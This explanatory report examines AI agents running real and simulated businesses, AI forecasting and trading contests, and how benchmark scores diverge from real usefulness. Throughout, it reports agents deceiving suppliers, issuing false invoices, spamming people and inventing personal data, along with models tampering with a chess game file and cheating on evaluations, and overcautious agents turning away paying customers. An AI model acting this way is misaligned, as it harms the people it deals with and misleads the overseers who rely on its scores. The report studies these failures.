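The order does not simply follow release dates. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 and made about $1,900 less, but Andon gives the Opus 5 figure a margin of error of about $2,100, so the drop could be chance. The order also doesn't match results on other tests of work. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 completed about the same share of freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, but Astra ended the simulated year with two-thirds more money.

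Vending-Bench 2 is more open than chess in one important way, because a model can write anything to a supplier instead of choosing from a fixed list of moves. In most other ways it is closed. The score is exact, the year has a fixed length, and Andon can rerun the simulation any number of times. The software adds every delivery to the inventory automatically. Most importantly, Andon programmed the demand, including how customers respond to price and weather, so a model never has to find out whether anybody wants a vending machine there.

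Andon also runs a version called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models compete at the same location. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 all earned less there than alone. Sol finished first in both settings, but its average fell from $14,428 alone to $10,530 in the Arena.

Some of the profit came from lying to suppliers, which could hurt a real shop because wholesalers may check such claims or stop trusting the buyer. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, it claimed a discount that its supplier had refused to give, and a new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so lying was not necessary for a high score.

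### The shop in Anthropic's office

The first well-known real trial was Project Vend, a small shop that Anthropic and Andon ran with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in spring 2025. It was only partly an open world. The customers were real, but Andon acted as the wholesaler without telling the model, and the model's emails reached only Andon.

The shop lost money. Its sharpest loss came when the model bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. The model raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get it for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

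On 31 March, the model described a conversation with an Andon employee called Sarah, who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered the episode.

Anthropic thought that better tools and stronger instructions would fix many of the failures. The second phase, which it described in December 2025, largely supported this. The shop moved to newer Claude models, got a system for keeping customer records, and had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline, but that agent approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused. Routine checks appear to have helped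 more than adding a second model that was also too lenient.

By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He thought agents did best at simple operations, and estimated that full automation was zero years away for a vending business, about two for a retailer like Walmart, and about five for health care. He has an interest in agents doing well, and nobody seems to have had a person run the same machine for comparison.

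In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let a version of the same agent run a machine in its newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing purposes", and it finished more than $1,000 in debt. The model and tools were similar to those in Anthropic's second phase, so the results probably differed mainly because the reporters tried harder to break the agent.

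Most of Andon's machines have had less attention. By August 2025 the company had seven, which had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon notes that this is sales, not profit.

### A café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. People made the coffee and took instructions from Mona by chat. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon hoped the losses came mostly from setup costs.

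Over the first two months, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge, the café paid suppliers about $15,000 and sold about $9,000 of food and drink. Sales were lower in the second month than in the first, as one would expect if some early customers came out of curiosity. Andon then switched to a different model. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still unprofitable in November. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded sales.

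Those fees would hardly matter in Vending-Bench 2, where a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, about 5% of the final balance. A café that sells eight coffees a day doesn't have that kind of income to cover them, and the model has to read messages, answer staff and check orders however few customers come in.

Andon's San Francisco store also opened in April 2026. An agent called Luna chooses the stock, prices, opening hours and suppliers, and it hired the two people who work there. Andon formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Luna spent about $13,000 in the first weeks, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the store was still losing money in September, though its staff were content.

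It isn't clear how much these losses reflect the agents' ability. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the store as having no clear purpose except marketing for Andon. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Andon calls the café a test for finding failures before agents work unsupervised, not a commercial venture. An owner who mainly wants to learn or attract attention may keep a hopeless shop open when an ordinary owner would close it. But the publicity should have brought in extra customers, which makes the low sales more discouraging.

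### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' most direct test of business judgement, let the models choose the business. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies on 30 November 2026. Each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. After 77 hours, all 15 companies had lost money.

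| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Average outgoings per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $282 |

The last column adds each model's revenue to its losses to show how much it spent. The 15 companies spent about $3,570 of their $15,000 and earned $826 in revenue. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that these figures exclude the cost of running the models, so the real losses were larger.

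An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have finished ahead of all 15 companies, since even the smallest loss, at an Astra company called Exhibit Volume, was $18. Astra came closest to doing this, spending an average of $65 per company on advertising and selling nothing. Andon remarked that Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was most profitable. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds Andon's comment that Astra had reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

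An investor can learn very little from the ranking about which model is better at business. Ranked by revenue, Claude would come first and Astra last. Claude recovered about 41 cents of every dollar it spent, Neon about 9 cents and Astra nothing. But Claude also lost the most. Its company, Same Day Funeral Programs, took in $338 from two customers and finished $503 down.

The short run explains much of this. A new company pays for its website and first advertisements at once, and it earns the money back slowly:

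profit after T days = T × (daily takings − daily costs) − set-up cost

A company that cost $200 to set up and then earned $10 a day would be about $170 down after 77 hours, so doing nothing would look like the better choice. But the company would break even on day 20 and be $3,450 ahead after a year. Vending-Bench 2 discourages doing nothing because it lasts a year and charges rent. An idle model would use up its $500 in 250 days and be shut down soon after.

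These are different versions of the three models in the September table, so the two tests can be compared only roughly. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra earned almost three times as much as Claude Fable 5.1. With real customers, the next version of Astra beat the next version of Fable on profit by spending less, but Fable made 11 sales and Astra made none. The simulation predicted the order of the official scores but not which model could find customers, which a new business needs to do first.

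Chance also strongly affects results this small. Claude spent about $156 per sale, so the $325 that Astra's companies spent on advertising might have brought in two or more sales at Claude's rate. Luck could explain some of the difference between two sales and none. Claude's second-place finish ahead of Neon is just as uncertain, because Claude's losses ranged from $95 to $503. Five companies per model are far too few to measure skill under these conditions. The dates also matter because the test began just before Christmas and several companies sold seasonal products.

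Others have run similar trials with fewer rules. Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* puts the loss at $447. The bank balance fell by only about $100, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

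Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and that Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck cancelled the invoices. The seven agents spent about $360 in the real world and about $2,800 on computing. If computing was a similar share of spending in Andon's test, the true losses there would be several times the published ones.

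Much like a game program, these agents had a single goal and very few limits, but they had no list of legal moves. A person would immediately rule out sending false invoices. Andon's ban on contacting strangers removed that option, and its agents behaved better but still could not make a profit.

### Why the businesses failed

Some of the failures come from limited memory. Hanna Petersson of Andon told the Associated Press that once an old order drops out of the text Mona can process, Mona forgets having placed it. That may be why the café ended up with 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. The café also bought too much bread on some days and missed the ordering deadline on others. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy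 it had written.

The same trouble appears when many things happen at once. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* journalists gave an Andon agent called Vendo dozens of requests. It lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the conference. Simulations cover this problem fairly well, since a year of Vending-Bench 2 also overflows a model's memory. But the simulation includes a perfect record of what is in the storeroom, which a real café has only if somebody counts the stock.

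Some bad orders had causes other than memory lapses. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Willison (2026), drawing on Andon's own account, reports that the agent also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Mona presumably had plenty of general knowledge about food such as eggs, but nobody had told it enough about this kitchen, and it didn't ask.

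Manipulation did the most damage where customers enjoyed it, as in Anthropic's office and the newsroom. Anthropic blamed part of the problem on Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too ready to agree. A program trained by self-play would have learned to expect an opponent. When an employee asked Claude why it gave staff a 25% discount although 99% of its customers were staff, it praised the point, announced that it would end the discount codes, and brought them back within days.

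Agents have become harder to trick. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters took control of their machine partly by using forged company documents. When a *Fortune* editor sent Vendo a forged letter on hotel notepaper, Vendo refused the request, along with others for firearms and marijuana. Different people made different attempts, so the comparison is loose, and 25 journalists could not try everything. As with KataGo, a defence against one trick is weak evidence that the agent will resist the next.

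Weak demand differs from the other causes because a better agent might not have fixed it. Fewer than ten purchases a day may mean that Mona chose the wrong menu or that the café is on the wrong street. In the 15-company test, all 12 sales came through Google advertisements, and Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical site run by people. Claude's 11 sales therefore imply roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have brought 26 sales and, at Claude's average price of $63, about $1,650 in revenue. Claude's five companies spent about $1,710, so they would still have fallen slightly short of breaking even, before any extra cost of serving the additional customers.

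Choosing a business means guessing at demand that nobody has measured. A simulation is useful here only if its designers already know how many people want a product, in which case they would not need the agent to find out. The trials in real shops are therefore better evidence of judgement in open worlds than the vending scores are.

Excess caution is the most surprising of the causes, because people usually worry about agents that do too much. Astra refused to agree to websites' terms of service for its companies, and it asked a person for help 21 times. It interpreted the 24-hour limit on delivery so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Bottleneck's agents showed similar caution. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

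Boldness did not bring many sales either. Neon finished tasks that the other two agents passed to a person, but it made only one sale. It twice typed invented birth dates into sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to invent a birth date and outsold both other agents, so honesty was not what held an agent back in this small sample.

### Is the gap closing?

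Andon thinks, based on the 15 companies, that models can't yet run a profitable business unaided but are getting close. There is a reasonable case for this. The Anthropic shop mostly stopped losing money in less than a year. Claude found eleven paying strangers in three days for businesses less than a week old, whereas none of the seven models in Bottleneck's trial found any in September, though they had less money and worse rules. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month.

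The café is the main counterevidence. It still lost money after seven months, despite a change of model, real baristas and plenty of free publicity. If growing experience alone could solve the problem, we should have seen that by then. The vending machine, where progress has been clearest, is also the most closed of the real businesses. It has a small set of products, customers already in the building, and no competitors except a free fridge.

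There is little evidence of how well people would do on the same task, which makes it hard to judge how close the models are to human performance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year. GPT-6 Astra makes about a quarter of that. If the best score keeps rising by $822 a month, it will take almost five more years to reach $63,000. Progress may not be linear, though, and the same models have improved much faster on other tests.

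But the $63,000 is a calculation of what a good strategy would earn, about $206 per day of normal trading, not an observed result. In the first version of Vending-Bench, one person made $844 while the best models made thousands, according to IntuitionLabs, but that simulation had easier suppliers. The models look hopeless next to the $63,000 and superhuman next to the $844, and neither figure comes from people who run vending machines for a living.

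The real trials also lack a fair comparison with people. Andon compares Claude's sales with a typical conversion rate for websites, but established sites have had time to improve their pages and drop products that don't sell. A fair comparison would give fifteen people $1,000 each, the same rules and the same 77 hours in December. Many of them would probably lose money too, and some would sensibly keep the $1,000. The agents should also run for months, so that set-up costs matter less and good ideas have time to work.

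Such a trial would still be hard to interpret. If the people lost $150 each and Claude lost $203, a firm could not tell whether to hire the people, use the model or do neither.

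## Forecasting and trading: learning from late and noisy results

Forecasting and trading are simpler than running a shop because nobody has to find a product or deal with a customer, and each prediction eventually proves right or wrong. They are therefore a good test of whether delay and noise alone can keep a machine from making superhuman decisions.

Suppose an investor bets once a month on whether a share price will rise or fall. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, while a skilled investor might be right 52% of the time. At the usual 95% level of confidence, telling a 52% record from guessing takes

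bets = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

The 0.02 is the investor's edge over guessing, and the 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single fifty-fifty result. Luck alone produces a deviation of more than 1.96 standard errors only one time in 20. At one bet a month, 2,400 bets take 200 years. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours, or roughly 2,400 games every two seconds. A home computer running a small program could play 2,400 games in minutes.

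The 200-year estimate is optimistic because an investor whose true rate is 52% has only about an even chance of showing a record that good after 2,400 bets. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 4,900 bets, or 400 years. The number of bets needed falls with the square of the edge, so someone who is right 60% of the time would need only about 96 bets, or eight years, for an even chance.

A machine can learn from noisy results if it has enough of them, but learning gets harder when they are scarce. Poker hands are very noisy, and Libratus learned to beat professionals by playing an enormous number of them. Delay does limited harm to a lender with thousands of loans running at once, because after the first few years some results arrive every week.

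### Getting more results

One remedy is to learn from many decisions at the same time. A bank that makes 2,400 loans this year doesn't need 200 years to judge its lending rule, provided that the loans succeed or fail independently. If any two results have a correlation of r, then n results are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 2,400 loans and a correlation of just 0.01, that comes to 96. If all the borrowers live in one town and its factory closes, the bank has learned mostly about the factory.

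Developers can also remove the delay by asking a language model about events that happened after its training text ends. If the text ends in December 2025, they can ask about March 2026 and mark the answer at once. They have to keep the model from reading later news, which a web search can easily bring up. *Curating the Future* describes a system that writes questions from daily news reports and lets the model search only a stored collection of articles. Training on the raw questions made the model worse at forecasting, and only carefully selected questions improved it.

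The type of question affects how noisy the training is. A model that reasons badly will still get about half of fifty-fifty questions right, and training will reward the bad reasoning. Asking who will become a country's next prime minister is better, because a lucky guess is much less likely. The remaining noise tends to cancel out over many examples. Language models already learn from noisy data when they are trained to predict text, since the next word is sometimes a typo that a good model wouldn't predict.

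Until recently, the best forecasting systems combined an ordinary language model with software that gathered relevant news, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic, a London company co-founded by former DeepMind researcher Toby Shevlane, has since trained some of its models directly on forecasting. Its system splits a question into parts, runs several research agents in parallel and merges their findings into a single probability, as Eclibra's *Мантic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) explains.

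A model trained on old questions learns how the world used to behave, which is a weakness where change is fast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in November it solved one, the Riemann hypothesis. That miss alone is weak evidence of bias, since 5% events should happen one time in 20, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence.

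### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and results. It is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 90%, and only the first one happens. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and the average is 0.31. Answering 50% every time would have given 0.25, a lower and therefore better score, because the one confident mistake outweighed the two good forecasts.

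The Brier score gives more information per question than a count of right and wrong answers, but chance still affects it heavily. On events with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 on average. On a single question, the better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. It therefore takes about 320 questions to distinguish the average gain from luck, more than most forecasting contests include.

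### Level with the best forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, converts Brier scores into an index with the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The figures in the middle column below come from Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, and the Brier scores are calculated from them using the formula.

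| Forecaster | ForecastBench index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary language model | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced the draw in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Harford notes that the institute itself admits this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

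Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects to the questions. A climate database can largely answer some of those that ForecastBench takes from public forecasting sites, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that its clients instead ask about novel political situations with little data. The company sells human superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to find fault, but the distinction is fair. Another problem is that the AI systems can see the current market price on these questions. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than repeating that price, and none clearly beat it.

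The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which people and machines answer the same questions. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. The winner, Mantic, finished ahead of 676 human entrants on about 60 questions, few enough that luck could have strongly affected the ranking. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings from about three weeks earlier, when Mantic was fifth with 533 points and another bot led with 661. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with a rival AI company, regards such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

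Metaculus has a stricter test too, in which ten professional forecasters face the ten best bots. It works like this:

1. Metaculus ranks all the bots on questions that the professionals don't answer, and the top ten form the bot team. A bot can't get into the team by being lucky on the questions that count.
2. The professionals get three days per question and can discuss it with one another. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and can't see the professionals' forecasts.
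3. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.
4. The bots' score is 100 × ln(b / h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to whatever happened.

If the professionals said 70%, the bots said 63% and the event happened, the bots would score −10.5. If it didn't happen, they would score +21, because they had given 37% to the right outcome against the professionals' 30%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score for each season:

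| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it less than 0.3% less. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart in about 93% of such contests, so the summer result is a statistical tie, though it doesn't prove that the teams are exactly equal. The spring test had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so it could easily have missed a smaller real difference.

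These results don't show that AI is superhuman at forecasting. The professionals have come out ahead in all six seasons, however narrowly, and Wilson reports that four of the ten individually beat every bot in the summer. The best AI systems can fairly be described as level with the best people on questions that resolve within months. ForecastBench's longest questions extend only a year ahead, so hardly anything is known about how AI systems do over ten years.

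Today's tie between people and machines could mean that people are near the limit of forecasting skill, or that machines are about to overtake them. Brier scores can't distinguish the two cases because they also depend on how predictable the events are. A perfect forecaster would average 0.097, the superforecasters' score, on events that nobody could call with more than 89% confidence, but a mediocre one could get the same score on easier events. The next few seasons will be more revealing, because if people are near the limit, the gap would stay near zero even as the models continue to improve.

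The human side of the comparison is also changing. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information, so the professionals' scores partly reflect what people can do with AI. He also says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Even if accuracy has stopped improving, anyone can now afford a good forecast on questions that would never have justified hiring a team of experts.

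### Why a good forecast may earn nothing

Unlike the weather, prices react to what traders believe. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 60 cents. A trader who correctly puts the chance at 70% can expect to make 10 cents. If rivals reach the same conclusion first, they will buy until the price is close to 70 cents, and the trader will make little or nothing from an equally accurate forecast.

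Harford mentions a test on interest rate decisions in which AI systems did as well as the market. That is excellent forecasting, but trading on it would lose a little money through fees.

Some people report much better results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one start-up founder describes an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on events, and another reports beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. But a gambler who staked everything on fair coin flips would turn $35 into $2 million about once in 57,000 attempts, and those who lost would not be presenting their results at a conference. A full list of the AI's bets would be far better evidence than the total, because luck can produce one huge run more easily than thousands of small wins. Small sums also grow faster, because a $35 bet can exploit a mispriced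 contract that has too few buyers and sellers to absorb $1 million.

The best-known public contest is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In October 2025 it gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts, with the same market data and instructions for all. They could borrow to make larger bets. After 17 days the results were as follows:

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
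| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together they lost about 28% of their money. The winner made only 43 trades, and fewer than a third were profitable, so its gain came from a few large wins. Investors often measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies from year to year. The time it takes for a trader's skill to show at the 95% level is

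years = (1.96 / Sharpe ratio)²

A trader with a ratio of 1, which is very good, would need almost four years to pass the test. To pass it in 17 days, a model would need a ratio of about 9, which hardly any investor has ever sustained. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which model trades best. The losses are slightly more informative, because a model that trades often with borrowed money pays fees whether it is lucky or not.

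Nof1 then ran a two-week contest on American stocks, with eight models and four sets of rules. An early version of Grok 4.20 was the only model to make an overall profit, of about 12%, and Qwen3 Max did not repeat its success. Different winners in the two contests are roughly what we would expect from luck. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and a model would probably be replaced before a contest had run long enough to show whether it was a good trader. Firms that make thousands of independent trades a day can learn much sooner whether their trading works, which is one reason automated trading first succeeded at high speed.

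### Measuring a ceiling

Nobody can observe the ceiling on skill directly, but researchers can get some idea of it by giving many teams the same data and seeing where they all stop improving. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine, and they saw the age-15 results for half of the families.

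Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on families whose results the teams had never seen, using

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions / squared errors from giving everyone the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. The best predictions reached about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be for someone who gave every child the same grade. A simple formula with four variables, which included the mother's education and how the child was doing at nine, did almost as well as the best machine learning. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to what really happened.

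This is good evidence of a ceiling for that data and roughly 2,100 training examples. More examples or better information about each family could raise it. Danish researchers tested the effect of more examples in 2023 with life2vec, a model built like a language model and trained on the health and job records of millions of people, arranged as sequences of events. It predicted who would die within four years about 11% better than earlier methods, a real but modest improvement.

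Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households and published the results in 2024. They found that some outcomes depended on events after the last survey, or on things no survey had asked about, and concluded that life outcomes would often stay unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Better surveys could capture some of the missing information, but a survey taken when a child is nine can't record events that happen at 14.

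Weather can be forecast much more accurately than families' futures. In 2024 DeepMind's GenCast, trained on four decades of past weather, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The European system had been improving for decades, but there was still room for a better one. Weather follows the same physical laws every day, and instruments around the world record it every few hours, whereas each family goes through its history once. Results are late and uncertain in both tasks, so noise alone doesn't tell us how much forecasts can still improve.

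### Choosing among given answers

Forecasters in contests receive a question and usually the possible answers. A manager also has to work out how the answer would change with each available action. In Alexander's example, who will win an election is an ordinary forecasting question, while how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won is a conditional one. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there told him that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

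Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. A weak economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the election, so the opposition's victory would predict a bad economy without causing one. Similarly, a shop that discounts only its slowest-selling products will find that discounts predict low sales. The owner needs to know how well the same product would sell with and without the discount.

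Nobody can rerun an election to measure the effect of one decision, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to measure its true effect, then compare that with what an AI forecaster predicted. The game is useful because it is closed. It is also easier to forecast than the real world, but the researchers hope that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in both.

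De Neufville points out that a probability for one outcome is of limited use to a decision-maker, who has to explore many alternatives. An AI forecaster could make exploring them much easier. The manager of the Stockholm café could ask it for the likely sales of 500 different menus in one morning. But someone would first have to come up with a good menu, or think to ask whether the café should move to another street.

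## Work where the feedback misleads

A forecaster can't game the Brier score, because reporting the probability they believe gives the best score on average. Most jobs have no measure like that. A school can raise its exam results by drilling pupils on old papers, and a hospital can shorten its waiting list by making it harder to join. The figures improve, but the pupils may know no more and the patients are no healthier. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control.

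### How a better agent does a worse job

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its telephone help line and rewards it for every call it closes. The company really wants solved problems. The agent works 480 minutes a day and could handle calls in any of these ways:

| Method | Minutes per call | Problems solved | Calls closed per day (the score) | Problems solved per day (the aim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
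| Work through the problem | 20 | 90% | 24 | 22 |
| Suggest the likeliest fix | 10 | 60% | 48 | 29 |
| Read out a standard script | 5 | 20% | 96 | 19 |
| Hang up | 1 | 0% | 480 | 0 |

An agent that moves from the first method to the second closes more calls and solves more problems, so the company will conclude that its reward works. After that, every increase in calls closed reduces the number of problems solved. The gap between the two grows from 2 to 19, then 77, then 480. A weak agent that never thinks of the script is more useful than a strong one that does, and early results with the weak agent don't reveal the problem. A manager would soon notice an agent that hangs up on everyone, but the script looks like real work from a distance, so it is probably the more dangerous method.

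Chess mostly avoids this problem because winning is both the score and the aim, so a program that gets better at raising its score gets better at chess. If developers rewarded the program for capturing pieces, it would learn to grab pawns while its king was in danger. The score is also reliable only if the program can't tamper with the software that enforces the rules. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, showed that some language models, when told to beat a strong chess program, edited the file that recorded the position instead of finding better moves.

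### Code that passes the tests

Programming has something close to the clear result of a chess game, because a computer can run tests on new code and report at once whether it passes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined how much those tests miss. METR gave early-2025 AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, then reviewed a sample of the results as the projects' maintainers would when deciding which changes to accept.

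The automatic tests checked only whether the code did its main job. The reviewers also looked for missing tests or documentation, bad formatting and other faults that make code hard to use. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission acceptable. Submissions that had passed every test still needed 26 minutes on average and at least 15, so none was acceptable as submitted.

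In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison, this time with judgements from maintainers, using SWE-bench, a popular set of coding tasks with an automatic grader. According to the trade site LeadDev, maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the AI-written changes that passed the grader, depending on the model. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that METR had mixed in, all of which the projects had already accepted.

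METR warned against reading too much into the result. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions would probably have fixed many of the faults. METR still regards such tests as useful, but as only one piece of evidence. The models were also older than those of late 2026, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age, because training a model on the grader's verdict doesn't reward it for writing documentation.

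The agents in these studies mostly left things out, but others have cheated. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning during an evaluation and caught many cases of cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats. When METR (2026) tried to measure the same model that June, the result depended heavily on what cheating the evaluators detected and how they treated it. An evaluator can count a dishonest run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and each choice gives a different score.

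### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) first timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, then let AI models try the same ones. For each model, METR fits a curve to predict success from how long the task takes a person, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

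chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model will succeed at about 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and at 25% of those that take 81 hours.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

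METR mostly uses software tasks with checkable answers because fitting the curve takes many attempts at many tasks, all scored by the same standard. A computer can do this scoring quickly, while experts would be slower and might disagree. But a task that is easy to score is also easy to train on, as the checkability view holds. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify answers, but cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much.

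A time horizon, like the number of calls closed, can therefore rise faster than general usefulness. Naam finds some sign of this inside OpenAI, where the length of tasks that models could complete in real use grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from benchmark scores. The two figures come from different methods, but that alone would not obviously make the gap between them grow.

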